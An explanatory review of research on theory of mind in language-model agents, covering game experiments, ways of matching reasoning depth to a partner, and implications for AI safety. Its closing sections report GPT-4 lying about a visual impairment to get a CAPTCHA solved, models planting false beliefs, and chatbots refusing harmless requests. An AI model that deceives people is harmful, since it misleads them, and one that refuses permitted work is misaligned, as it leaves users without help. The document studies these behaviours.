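Without the extra instruction, DeepSeek worked in only 1 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 5 per cent. An employer that learns from experience will soon catch an employee who never works, so these models lost points by reasoning too little about the employer rather than too much.

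Asking for a prediction helped all three models, but probably not because they understood the employer better. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, DeepSeek's were no better than chance, and Gemini's were significantly worse, yet DeepSeek and Gemini both earned much more than before. DeepSeek began working in 40 per cent of rounds, which made it harder to predict. Groups of players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, which fits the explanation that being less predictable helped.

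In the other game, the models played rock-paper-scissors against the kind of programmed opponents that Buergi and colleagues had used, at depths DoM(-1), DoM(0) and DoM(1). They gained a point for each win and lost a point for each defeat. Sohail and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because language models favour some of the usual names over others. They tested only GPT-5 and DeepSeek in this game.

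GPT-5 earned significantly more than people, both overall and against each of the three opponents. To see whether it was adjusting its depth of reasoning, the researchers applied CHASE, the model from Buergi and colleagues' experiment that estimates how deeply a player believes the opponent is reasoning. GPT-5 most often reasoned exactly one level deeper than each opponent, while people clearly did so only against the simplest one.

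This agrees with the evidence from Buergi and colleagues' experiment that being able to reason more deeply than needed doesn't necessarily make a player perform worse.

However, the comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because GPT-5 had the last ten rounds in its instructions and no time limit, while people had to remember the earlier moves and choose within three seconds. The estimates of depth are also less certain than the scores, because the researchers left out the 45 per cent of rounds in which CHASE didn't detect a clear belief about the opponent. Players who matched their opponent's depth more often didn't earn significantly more in any group, so we can't be sure that matching is why GPT-5 won.

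#### A possible cost of predicting

DeepSeek's results show that an instruction to think about the opponent can help against one opponent and hurt against another. The table shows how much each group's average score per round changed with each extra level of depth in the opponent.

| Player | Change per level |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.057 |
| People | -0.032 |
| DeepSeek, asked to predict first | -0.116 |
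| DeepSeek | -0.233 |

Asking DeepSeek for a prediction halved the decline in its score as opponents got deeper, but didn't significantly change its overall score. The instruction must therefore have lowered its score against simple opponents by roughly as much as it raised it against deep ones. If scores changed by the same amount from each level to the next, the instruction lowered DeepSeek's score by about 0.12 points a round against the simplest opponent, or nearly 5 points over a 40-round game, and raised it by about the same amount against the deepest.

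Models fitted to DeepSeek's play suggest that it reasoned less deeply when instructed to predict. Without the instruction, CHASE described its choices best, so DeepSeek seemed to adjust to the opponent's depth. With the instruction, its choices best fitted a simpler strategy of tracking how often the opponent made each move and playing the best reply. That is roughly DoM(0), the right depth for the simplest opponent, so DeepSeek's loss against that opponent seems to need an explanation other than overmentalising.

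GPT-5 earned about 0.11 points less per round against the simplest opponent than against the deepest, whereas people did slightly better against the simplest. GPT-5 may have overestimated the simplest opponent's reasoning in some rounds, but the deepest opponent's strategy may also have been easier to exploit once GPT-5 had worked it out.

### Two agents that have to coordinate

When two agents share a goal, a misjudgement by one hurts both, whereas in rock-paper-scissors it benefits the opponent. Mu and colleagues tested the shared-goal case with agents built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which newer models have superseded. They set each agent's depth of mentalising (DoM). For a DoM(0) agent, for example, they had the model predict what a partner that does not reason about other agents would do, then choose a move that suits that prediction.

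In the simplest task, two agents each choose A or B in each of 15 rounds. They get 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same, so the maximum is 75. They can't communicate, and they start from a round in which both chose the same option.

Suppose both have just chosen A. The table shows what an agent does next if it can see only its partner's last move.

| Agent's depth | What it expects its partner to do | What it does |
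|---|---|---|
| DoM(-1) | Treats the partner's A as fixed | Switches to B |
| DoM(0) | Switch to B | Stays with A |
| DoM(1) | Stay with A | Switches to B |

Two DoM(0) agents both stay with A because each leaves the switching to the other. They get nothing, and the next round begins the same way. Two DoM(-1) agents both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and so on until the game ends. A DoM(-1) agent paired with a DoM(0) agent succeeds at once because only the DoM(-1) agent switches.

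Mu and colleagues ran each pairing 30 times. They also tried a version of the game in which agents saw how often their partner had made each choice so far. In another task, based on the video game Overcooked, two agents share a small kitchen and have up to 100 steps to cook and deliver an onion soup. The table shows the average results, with a range if swapping the agents' positions changed them.

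| Pair | Points, seeing last move | Points, seeing totals | Steps in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoM(-1) and DoM(-1) | 0 | 11.7 | 100 |
| DoM(0) and DoM(0) | 0 | 0 | 96.4 |
| DoM(1) and DoM(1) | 0 | 12.3 | 83.5 |
| DoM(-1) and DoM(1) | 0 | 16.0 to 22.0 | 95.0 to 99.1 |
| DoM(-1) and DoM(0) | 75 | 75 | 43.8 to 44.2 |
| DoM(0) and DoM(1) | 75 | 75 | 48.9 to 51.0 |

Pairs of agents one level apart coordinated perfectly in the choice game and finished the soup in about half the time other pairs took. In two tasks where the agents had to get past each other on a small grid, pairs one level apart needed 6 to 8 steps on average, while other pairs needed 23 to 30 (the limit was 30 steps).

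The two agents that model nobody did as badly as any pair, so too much depth can't explain every failure. Most of the failures aren't overmentalising in the formal sense. Mu and colleagues attribute the failure of two DoM(0) agents to overthinking, but each agent underestimates the other, believing that its partner models nobody when the partner is modelling it. Two DoM(1) agents also underestimate each other. The only overmentaliser in the table is the DoM(1) agent with a DoM(-1) partner.

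The choice game also exaggerates the importance of depth. Two players tossing coins would average 37.5 points, while the agents that did worst scored zero. They did worse than chance because they were copies of the same model in identical positions, and Mu and colleagues had set them to choose with very little randomness, so both made the same choice. The researchers compare the problem to two drivers who meet on a narrow road and swerve to the same side. Most countries have solved that problem with a rule that everyone keeps to one side, which requires no theory of mind.

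With only two options, the agents' moves alternate with depth, so a larger overestimate of a partner's depth can do less harm than a smaller one, as in rock-paper-scissors. A DoM(2) agent, for example, would stay with A, as a DoM(0) agent does, so it would coordinate perfectly with a DoM(-1) partner despite overestimating it by two levels.

#### When a mismatch matters less

In a three-option version of the choice game, agents still score by choosing differently, but each can now score with either of the two options its partner doesn't choose. Mu and colleagues also made the agents choose more randomly. Mismatched pairs did much better than in the two-option game, averaging between 35 and 66 points, compared with 47 to 74 for matched pairs.

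When the agents could see only their partner's last move, one of the matched pairs, a DoM(0) agent with a DoM(1) agent, did worse than the overmentalising pair, a DoM(1) agent with a DoM(-1) agent. The matched pair averaged 46.5 points in one order and 61 in the other, while the overmentalising pair averaged 64 to 66. Players who chose at random would have averaged 50.

A likely reason is that a deeper agent has to make more guesses. If the only options are A and B, a DoM(1) agent that expects its partner to avoid B can predict that the partner will choose A. Adding a third option, C, means the agent has to guess between A and C. Each extra layer of reasoning adds another guess, which can be wrong even when the agent is right about its partner's depth. But Mu and colleagues changed the number of options and the randomness at the same time, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

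### Does deeper reasoning make agents worse?

Mu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which reasoning more deeply about others didn't always improve language-model agents' performance in cooperative or competitive tasks. Researchers had suggested that the models might be bad at reasoning through several layers, or that the extra layers might lead them to read too much into what others do. Mu and colleagues propose instead that the problem is often a mismatch between the agents.

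If the first explanation is right and the model can't reason at DoM(1), its DoM(1) agents should fail even with the right partner. But in the choice game with two options, DoM(1) agents scored a perfect 75 with DoM(0) partners. In Overcooked, pairs with a DoM(1) agent took about 5 to 7 steps longer than pairs without one, even when the agents were one level apart. Mistakes in the longer chain of reasoning could account for this delay, but it is small compared with the 40 or so steps that a mismatch usually adds.

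Deeper theory of mind can also look harmful in an agent's average results because of the choice of partners. When Mu and colleagues paired agents with a range of partners in Overcooked, DoM(-1) agents took 65 steps on average, DoM(0) agents 56 and DoM(1) agents 60. But DoM(0) agents had more partners that suited them, because DoM(0) was the only one of the three fixed depths with another depth directly above and below it. If the researchers had added DoM(2) agents, the same would have been true of DoM(1). The averages alone therefore don't show that one layer of theory of mind helps and a second does harm.

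Two agents without any explicit theory of mind did better still. A simple planning program took 54 steps on average, and an agent that had learned the game by practising with a population of other agents took 49. An agent with a good routine may not need to reason about its partner, at least in a kitchen with one pot and one recipe.

The fixed-depth agents couldn't revise their assumptions about their partners, whereas GPT-5 could adjust its depth in rock-paper-scissors and seemed to do so without being told to. The games and models were too different to compare directly, but the contrast suggests that depth does the most harm when an agent can't change it.

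## Methods for matching depth to the partner

An agent that can change its depth of reasoning still has to find out how deeply its partner reasons. It could consider several depths at once, or keep count of which depth predicts its partner best. It could also reason shallowly and watch for behaviour that doesn't fit its predictions, or check whether it needs theory of mind at all.

### Considering several depths at once

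In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, a player expects to meet partners at every depth below its own. With the model's average of 1.5 steps, a DoM(2) player starts out expecting 28 per cent of its partners to be at DoM(-1), 41 per cent at DoM(0) and 31 per cent at DoM(1).

*A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games* derives the model's Poisson distribution from the assumption that working memory limits each extra step of reasoning more than the one before.

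People seem to expect others to reason at a mixture of depths. Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017), in *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, had some participants play games and asked others to predict their choices. The predictors often expected a few players to choose naively and others to choose the best response to those naive choices.

A small calculation shows what the mixture would do for the DoM(2) receiver in the ultimatum game, which lost money because it couldn't consider a simple threshold sender. Suppose we add that sender to its list but make the receiver very suspicious, so that it starts out 90 per cent sure that it faces a scheming DoM(1) sender. A threshold sender nearly always opens with 0, and a random sender does so one time in eleven. Let us say that a schemer does so one time in a hundred. After an opening offer of 0, Bayes' rule gives

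$$P(\text{threshold}\mid 0)=\frac{0.05\times 1}{0.05\times 1+0.90\times 0.01+0.05\times\frac{1}{11}}\approx 0.79$$

If the receiver rejects that offer, a threshold sender will almost certainly offer 0.1 next. Suppose a schemer, who wants to look random, does so one time in eleven.

| Sender | Before the game | After an offer of 0 | After a second offer of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemer, DoM(1) | 90% | 14% | 1.6% |
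| Threshold sender, DoM(-1) | 5% | 79% | 97.6% |
| Random sender, DoM(-1) | 5% | 7% | 0.8% |

Two offers are enough to overturn a strong suspicion. But if the receiver had given the threshold sender a starting probability of zero, as a strict level-k player does, no number of offers could have raised that probability.

A schemer could respond by posing as a threshold sender, but it would then have to raise its offer after every rejection, and the receiver would earn about as much as from a real threshold sender. Posing as a random sender costs the schemer little more than a generous opening offer. A longer list of candidates therefore gives less protection against disguises that cost the schemer little.

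The main drawback is the amount of computing. A strict DoM(*k*) agent needs a single chain of models, one inside the other. If the agent considers every lower depth, and each partner it imagines does the same, the number of models roughly doubles with each level:

$$N_{\text{strict}}(k)=k+1\qquad\qquad N_{\text{mixed}}(k)=2^{k+1}-1$$

That makes 7 models instead of 3 at DoM(2), and 63 instead of 6 at DoM(5). A program can save work by reusing identical models, but each model may also require planning ahead. A 12-round ultimatum game with eleven possible offers and two possible responses in each round can unfold in $22^{12}$, or about 13 quadrillion, ways.

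### Counting prediction errors

Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's depth during the game. It imagines three partners, at DoM(-1), DoM(0) and DoM(1), and goes through the same steps in every round:

1. It works out what each imagined partner would do next.
2. It picks one of these predictions, favouring imagined partners that have made few errors so far.
3. It chooses the action that goes best with that prediction.
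4. It sees what the real partner does, and adds one error to the count of every imagined partner that got it wrong.

The researchers tried two rules for the second step. Follow-the-Leader always uses the imagined partner with the fewest errors. Hedge chooses at random, but makes an imagined partner less likely to be chosen the more errors it has made. If $L_k$ is the number of errors by the imagined partner at depth $k$, the probability of using it is

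$$P_k=\frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

Each error therefore cuts an imagined partner's weight by 63 per cent.

Suppose two agents have both just chosen A in the game where they score 5 points a round by choosing different options. The imagined partners at DoM(-1) and DoM(1) will switch to B, while the one at DoM(0) will stay with A. If the real partner is at DoM(0), Hedge has a one-in-three chance of using the right prediction in the first round. If it fails, its chance rises to 58 per cent in the second round and 79 per cent in the third. Once the two agents have chosen differently, all three imagined partners make the same prediction, so the agent learns nothing more about its partner's depth but keeps scoring.

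The table shows the average results for this game and for the Overcooked kitchen task, in which fewer steps are better. It gives a range if swapping the agents' positions changed the result.

| Partner | Points, Follow-the-Leader | Points, Hedge | Steps, Follow-the-Leader | Steps, Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoM(-1) | 75 | 72.8 to 73.3 | 43.5 to 45.3 | 46.6 to 47.5 |
| DoM(0) | 70 | 70 | 51.8 to 52.2 | 53.2 to 57.6 |
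| DoM(1) | 75 | 72.8 to 73.0 | 45.3 to 47.7 | 46.0 to 47.8 |
| Another adaptive agent | 0 | 68.2 | 51.2 | 50.5 |

With partners of fixed depth, both versions did almost as well as agents that had the right depth from the start. Follow-the-Leader lost exactly one round to the DoM(0) partner, as expected if it starts by assuming the simplest partner and corrects itself after one mistake. DoM(-1) and DoM(1) partners make the same moves in this game, so Follow-the-Leader can't tell them apart, but the best response to both is the same.

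Two Follow-the-Leader agents playing together never scored. Each expects the other to switch, so both stay with A. Each then concludes that the other is the kind of partner that stays, so both switch to B. This evens out the error counts, so the agents go back to their first assumption. They also did badly in the two tasks where agents have to get past each other on a grid, taking an average of 21 and 27 steps out of a possible 30. Hedge agents needed only 8 and 9, because their random choices soon differ and break the pattern.

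Hedge also has a mathematical guarantee. Over $T$ rounds with $N$ imagined partners, the number of extra errors it makes compared with always using the best imagined partner grows no faster than $\sqrt{T\log N}$. This guarantee is of little use if even the best imagined partner describes the real one poorly.

How fast the agent learns its partner's depth depends on when partners of different depths start to behave differently. In one Overcooked game, nothing in the first four steps distinguished the possible partners. At step 5, both agents headed for the pot. A DoM(-1) partner walked into the adaptive agent's way, whereas a DoM(0) partner waited. The adaptive agent adjusted its next move accordingly.

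Mu and colleagues also paired the adaptive agent with the planning program and the practice-trained agent that had done well in Overcooked without explicit theory of mind. Follow-the-Leader put 93 per cent of its weight on DoM(-1) for the planner and 80 per cent for the trained agent, so it mostly avoided overmentalising. Hedge split its weight more evenly for the trained agent, with 55 per cent on DoM(-1) and 36 per cent on DoM(1).

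Across all partners in Overcooked, the adaptive agent took 48 steps on average with Follow-the-Leader and 49 with Hedge, so it did about as well as the trained agent.

The adaptive agent offers less benefit in situations like the three-option game, where mismatched pairs of fixed-depth agents already did fairly well. Mu and colleagues conclude that adapting helps most when the best action is clear and both agents choose it reliably. They did not test the adaptive agent in the three-option game, so it is unclear how much adapting would help there.

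The method also takes more computing than using a fixed depth. Simulating the three imagined partners takes up to six calls to the language model per step, before the agent makes its own choice. A DoM(0) agent needs two calls in total.

All of these tasks were fully cooperative, so no partner had a reason to hide its depth, but a competitor might. If a competitor behaves like a DoM(-1) player for ten rounds, and the predictions from the other two imagined partners are wrong every time, those two fall ten errors behind. Follow-the-Leader then needs at least ten rounds of contrary evidence before it switches. Hedge also keeps counting old errors, so after the same ten rounds it is about 22,000 times more likely to use the DoM(-1) prediction than either of the others.

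### Noticing that something is wrong

Deeper reasoners can easily exploit shallow ones, which is a good reason to reason deeply. The ℵ-IPOMDP of Alon and colleagues (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) is meant to make shallow reasoning safer. An agent that uses it only checks whether its partner behaves like any of the partners it knows about, without trying to work out what a deceiver is planning.

The agent runs two tests on each type of partner on its list:

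- **Typical behaviour.** If the type's actions don't depend on what happened before, the agent compares how often each action has occurred with how often it should have. Otherwise, it simulates many sequences of the type's actions and compresses each one with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. A real sequence that shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones is suspicious. Ten identical offers, for example, shrink more than ten random ones.
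- **Expected reward.** The agent simulates how much it should have earned by now with this type of partner, and checks whether its actual earnings are within the normal range.

The agent rules out any type that fails either test for the rest of the game. Once no types are left, it stops acting on its beliefs and switches to a fallback policy. In the ultimatum game, this policy is a grim trigger, where the receiver rejects every offer until the end. This hurts the receiver too, but a DoM(1) sender can foresee it and so has a reason not to provoke it.

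A DoM(1) sender might pose as random by offering 0.3, then offer 0 five times. A truly random sender would have offered about 3.0 in total over the six rounds, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. This sender has offered only 0.3, more than three standard deviations too low. Bayes' rule alone would have left the receiver believing that the sender was random.

#### Results in two games

In Alon and colleagues' simulations, the DoM(1) sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and give away more. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. But a fairer split didn't always increase the receiver's reward. Against the sender with a threshold of 0.1, some settings reduced that reward only slightly, while others more than halved it. The sender with a threshold of 0.5 played only when the tests were lenient.

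Strict tests also harmed the receiver when the sender really was random. The reward test accepts totals between two percentiles, $\omega$ and $1-\omega$. With $\omega$ set to 0.3, as in some of the simulations, only the middle 40 per cent of totals pass, so a random sender has a 60 per cent chance of failing any single check. The chance is still 20 per cent with $\omega$ at 0.1, and one failure is permanent. A strict test may fail random senders more reliably than deceivers, because a deceiver that knows the limits can keep its offers within them.

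The other game is zero-sum. One of two payoff tables applies throughout, and each table shows how much the row player gains and the column player loses. The row player may know which table applies, but the column player doesn't, and neither sees any payoffs until the end.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | -2 |
| **Game 2, Top** | 0 | 4 | -2 |
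| **Game 2, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player that knows it is in Game 1 plays Top, which has the higher average payoff. A DoM(0) column player works this out and plays Middle, so neither gains anything. A DoM(1) row player plays Bottom to suggest that they are in Game 2, hoping that the column player will choose Left and lose 4. A DoM(2) column player recognises the bluff and plays Right, so the row player loses 2 each round.

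Alon and colleagues then gave the outwitted row player the typical-behaviour test. The row player detected that no DoM(0) opponent would play like this, and fell back on the minimax rule of choosing the row with the least bad worst outcome. In Game 1, that row is Top, whose worst outcome is 0, compared with -2 for Bottom. The column player's best reply was Middle, and both players got 0. The row player therefore stopped bluffing and losing without working out how the column player had beaten it.

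#### When the alarm is too sensitive

Alon and colleagues warn that an oversensitive detector can make an agent act paranoid without any overmentalising. A DoM(0) receiver with strict tests breaks off relations with a harmless random sender, even though it does not model the sender as thinking about it. This complicates the clinical theory, because suspicious behaviour could come from either too much depth or an oversensitive detector. One possible difference is that an overmentaliser could describe the plot they suspect, whereas someone with an oversensitive detector would only feel that something was wrong.

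The reward test designed by Alon and colleagues also fails when the agent earns more than expected, although they note that this can be switched off. An unusually generous partner might therefore set off the alarm, much as adding $2 to the offer of a free cookie made people less likely to take it.

The alarm would not have helped the DoM(2) receiver that mistook a threshold sender for a random one. Eleven identical offers of 0.1 would certainly have failed the tests, but the receiver would then have rejected every later offer, even when the sender offered more. It would have earned less than the 1.1 it got by accepting the offers of 0.1. It needed a fallback that tried rejecting offers and then accepted a better one.

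Alon and colleagues recognise that the alarm can go off for partners that are simpler than the agent expects, even though the agent could model them. They suggest having the agent consider all the lower depths too, as in the cognitive hierarchy model. They also suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence, so that one odd move doesn't end the relationship.

### Checking whether theory of mind is needed

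The methods so far assume that the agent should be thinking about its partner's mind, or at least about what kind of partner it has. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, argue that this is a decision in its own right. They divide any theory-of-mind task into two steps. An agent first decides whether to think about other minds and how deeply, and then works out what those minds contain. If $X$ is the situation, $Y$ is what the agent wants to know and $k$ is the depth it has chosen, the second step is to find

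$$P\bigl(Y\mid do(\mathrm{DoM}(k)),X\bigr)$$

The *do* means that the agent has set the depth itself. An agent can go wrong by using theory of mind when it isn't needed, by using too little, or by choosing the right depth and then reasoning badly. A wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

Wagner and colleagues argue that existing tests of language models examine only the second step, because the required depth is obvious from the questions. For example, a question about where Anne thinks Sally will look plainly involves two people's beliefs. To check this, they took 100 questions from each of two difficult benchmarks, HiToM and FANToM, and asked three OpenAI models how many layers of belief each question involved. The table shows how often the models were right, as a range that covers answers with and without written reasoning.

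| Model | HiToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43 to 45% | 52 to 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 92 to 100% | 86 to 92% |

Earlier researchers had found that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 31.5 per cent of the HiToM questions and 10.1 per cent of the FANToM questions correctly. It was therefore better at naming a question's depth than at answering it. The models named the depth equally well with or without the story, so the wording of the question was enough.

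This is good evidence that the benchmarks don't test whether a model can choose its depth. It doesn't show that models choose well when nobody hints at the answer, as is normal outside a test. Even the official depths are debatable. For example, FANToM counts one layer in a question about one person's beliefs about how another deals with a problem, although dealing with a problem also involves intentions.

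#### What a decision rule might look like

Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a rule for the first step. An agent starts thinking about the other party's mind when

$$\lambda_1 I+\lambda_2(1-A)+\lambda_3\left|\frac{S}{P}-1\right|>\theta$$

$I$ measures how much the parties' information differs, and $A$ measures how well the agent can solve the problem without theory of mind. $S$ is the agent's own sophistication, and $P$ is its estimate of the other party's. The $\lambda$s are weights, and $\theta$ is the threshold for starting to use theory of mind. A second check lets the agent discard its conclusions about the other mind if they seem unreliable.

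The estimate $P$ could reintroduce overmentalising. In Gurney's model, agents begin by assuming that others are like themselves, then adjust to what they observe. Suppose an agent has a sophistication of 0.9, its partner's behaviour suggests 0.2, and the agent gives its own level 80 per cent of the weight. It will estimate its partner's sophistication at 0.76, which is much closer to its own level than to the level the behaviour suggests. Gurney has not yet simulated the model. The rule also determines only whether the agent starts mentalising. How deep it goes depends on its capacity and on whether another round of reasoning seems worth the effort.

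Theory of mind contributes little in some situations. Gurney describes a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build AI coaches that could understand the members of search-and-rescue teams. The teams could do well in the experiments without much social interaction, so the coaches' theory of mind was largely redundant.

Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) argue in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* that people often manage without theory of mind. If a colleague asks you to open a window, you probably get up without thinking about why they asked. You might wonder about their motives only when you notice that they are sitting closer to the window than you are. Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend that AI systems also follow familiar routines until something unexpected happens. They warn that a system that always reasons deeply could overestimate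 its human partners.

A model can also learn when to use theory of mind. In *Routing Belief States*, a paper in the collection *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Kumar and Jha trained a language model with a gate between two ways of answering, one for questions about beliefs and one for questions about facts. The model answered 99.84 per cent of the questions in the SimpleToM benchmark correctly. But they trained the gate to respond to questions containing words such as "think" and "know", and some social situations, such as a friend not waving back, don't provide those cues.

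How much a model thinks is separate from how many minds it imagines inside one another. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, two older reasoning models, scored lower on theory-of-mind tests when made to think harder. Limiting the length of their reasoning improved results. Some models also did much better on HiToM without multiple-choice options, which suggests that they had been trying to match the options instead of working through the story. The lower scores are therefore not necessarily evidence of overmentalising.

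### A partner who plays dumb

Nobody seems to have tested the four methods against the same set of partners, so we can only compare them by how they work. The hardest case for all of them is a partner who pretends to be simple, because the agent then reasons less deeply about someone who requires deeper reasoning.

Suppose again that a partner acts simple for ten rounds and then starts to exploit the agent. An error-counting agent like Mu and colleagues' would take about ten more rounds to recover. A Bayesian agent that initially gave this kind of deceiver a 20 per cent probability would still give it 20 per cent after the ten rounds, since an honest simple partner would have behaved in the same way. If the deceiver is certain to make the first exploitative move and an honest partner would make it only one time in a hundred, that move raises the probability to 96 per cent. The agent recovers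 almost at once, but only because it had enough depth to model the deceiver beforehand.

| Method | Speed | Cost | Against feigned simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several depths at once | Fast if the depths behave differently | High, and roughly doubles with each level | Good if the deceiver is on the list |
| Counting errors | One or two rounds in simple games | Moderate, with a few predictions per step | Slow to recover after a long act |
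| Watching for anomalies | Reacts only once behaviour looks odd | Many simulations, but no deeper models | Limits the deceiver's profit |
| Checking first | Immediate | Low while theory of mind is off | Poor unless the agent keeps checking |

An agent could also combine these methods by following a routine by default, using an alarm to notice when the routine fails, and only then considering partners who reason more deeply. Alon and colleagues suggest something similar, in which the alarm prompts the agent to reason more deeply instead of retaliating. This would limit computation with honest partners and avoid ending a relationship over one strange move. But a deceiver who knew about this arrangement could set off the alarm to make the agent waste effort. Alon and colleagues also warn that responding to deeper reasoning with still deeper reasoning could become a computationally demanding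 arms race.

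## What the findings mean for AI safety

An AI agent can do harm by overmentalising even if it has no harmful goal. It only has to overestimate its partner's cunning and act on that belief. Alon and colleagues drew the connection to AI safety when they presented their pilot simulations in 2023, but they mention machines only in passing in the fuller paper.

Suppose two agents have the same goals and information, but one judges its partner's depth of reasoning correctly and the other overestimates it. The claim is that the second agent will sometimes act in ways that leave itself, its partner or both worse off. Giving it better goals wouldn't prevent this, because there is nothing wrong with its goals. Deeper reasoning could even make the problem worse, since each level that a strict level-k agent gains increases its error about a simple partner.

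Such an agent might refuse honest offers, accept bad ones, misread its users or provoke conflict, but the evidence for these harms is uneven. In the main simulations, the overmentalising receiver lost most of its money by accepting poor offers, not by refusing good ones. An AI buyer with the same fault might pay a supplier's opening price every time because it thinks haggling is pointless. The best evidence that overmentalising leads to refusing honest offers comes from people who turned down cookies and cheap flights. The closest evidence of conflict comes from the Centipede Game, where a player that expected its partner to take the money early took it first, and both earned less.

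In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) imagines a user who complains to an AI assistant about their boss. The assistant sends the boss a resignation email, but the user only wanted to ask for clarification about a new project. Street notes that language models may be more prone to such mistakes than people are, because they can't see a face or hear a tone of voice. The paper describes the mistake as misconstruing a goal, but it can also be interpreted as overmentalising in the clinical sense of going beyond the evidence. It isn't overmentalising in the formal sense, because guessing that someone wants to resign takes only DoM(0).

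### Deception is a separate worry

Researchers who write about theory of mind and AI safety mostly worry about systems that understand people too well. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) lists invasion of privacy and groups of agents becoming misaligned together among the risks. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls theory of mind "dual-use". An agent that understands our goals can serve them better, but it can also deceive us or cooperate with other agents against us.

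Street gives the example of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, which got someone to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out) by claiming to be a person with a visual impairment. The lie worked because the person was ready to believe it. An overmentalising agent, by contrast, does harm because it is wrong about the other party.

| Problem | View of the other party | Needs a reason to mislead? | Who usually loses |
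|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Accurate | Yes | The other party |
| Overmentalising | Credits them with too much | No | The agent, its partner or both |
| Undermentalising | Credits them with too little | No | The agent, its partner or both |

An overmentalising agent might deceive an honest partner because it believes it is defending itself. The DoM(2) receiver hides its threshold from a scheming sender, and it has the same reason to hide it from a harmless sender that it mistakes for a schemer.

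Models already have some skill at shaping what others believe. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues asked six models and a group of people to make a character in a small simulated world believe something. They had to do this by moving objects and sending characters from room to room, without telling the character anything. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of tasks and was the only model to beat the people, though its results varied more than theirs when the context changed.

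All the models, like the people, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues find this mildly reassuring, although a model could be worse at deceiving than at informing and still deceive well.

### The case for more theory of mind

One can also argue that AI agents have too little theory of mind. As more of them act for people and companies, they will deal with strangers whose interests partly conflict with theirs. Current models can put up little resistance to someone who attacks them repeatedly in one conversation. An agent that recognised what the attacker wanted could end the conversation or warn others.

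Better theory of mind would also help attackers, but perhaps less than it would help defenders. A defender only has to recognise hostile intent, while an attacker has to keep up a deception and adapt it as the victim responds. If defenders do gain more, improving everyone's theory of mind would make people and agents safer on balance.

This is plausible, and the models' difficulty with false beliefs is consistent with it. But Slater and colleagues did not test how well models detect deception, so their result covers only half of the comparison. Defence is also harder than the argument implies. An agent that suspects everyone will recognise every attacker but be useless to everyone else. A defender has to recognise honest intent as well, which the simulated DoM(2) receiver struggled to do.

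Too little theory of mind can also do damage. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists it among six ways a company's AI agents can fail together. In its example, one agent at a retailer forecasts that demand for retro games consoles will surge by 300 per cent. An inventory agent places huge orders, assuming that prices will stay the same. A pricing agent sees the same forecast and raises prices by 250 per cent. Customers lose interest, and the company is left with warehouses full of consoles.

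The inventory agent could have avoided this by considering what the pricing agent would do with the forecast, and ordering less. But suppose it reasoned one step further and decided that the pricing agent would foresee the glut and keep prices down. It would then place the huge order after all. If the pricing agent had not foreseen the glut, the warehouses would be as full as if the inventory agent had never considered what the pricing agent would do.

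This example suggests that the two positions mostly don't conflict. Capacity is how deeply an agent can reason about others, and calibration is how well the depth it uses suits its partner. The argument about defence supports more capacity, while the work on overmentalising supports better calibration. Reid and colleagues define the failure as not making correct assumptions about what other agents know, want and do, which can happen when an agent thinks too much about others or too little. All their examples involve agents that think too little about each other, perhaps because Reid and colleagues consider only agents under one organisation's control and leave out adversaries.

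Knowing about a trick makes even a well-calibrated agent slower to trust honest partners whose behaviour happens to resemble it, just as the DoM(2) receiver was slower to trust random senders.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses a harmless request because it wrongly infers a bad purpose looks like an everyday case of overmentalising. Developers publish some figures on such refusals, but these seldom show why a system refused. The sources below don't call these refusals overmentalising, so the comparison is an interpretation.

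The decline in refusals is evidence against the idea that models refuse mundane requests because they think too hard about their users. Hyperdimensional's *Heiliger Dankgesang* recalls that models often refused such requests in 2023 and do so much less now, and attributes the earlier refusals to weak models and crude safeguards. If overmentalising were the cause, more capable models should have refused more often. This evidence isn't conclusive, because developers were also trying to reduce refusals.

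Anthropic's recent Claude models show why it matters which part of a system refuses a request. Anthropic releases its most capable model in two versions: Fable, for general use, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted organisations. The model itself can refuse a request. In Fable, separate programs called classifiers also check for dangerous uses of biology and cybersecurity, and when they block a request, an older Claude model answers it instead.

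Refusals of harmless requests seldom come from the model itself. Anthropic reported very low rates of them for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it has since replaced, but the classifiers intervened more often. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no classifier intervention in more than 95 per cent of sessions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi estimated that about 5 per cent of a user's ordinary queries triggered the safeguards.

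Independent testers encountered them even more often. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8 per cent of its tasks, mostly science questions, to the older model. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

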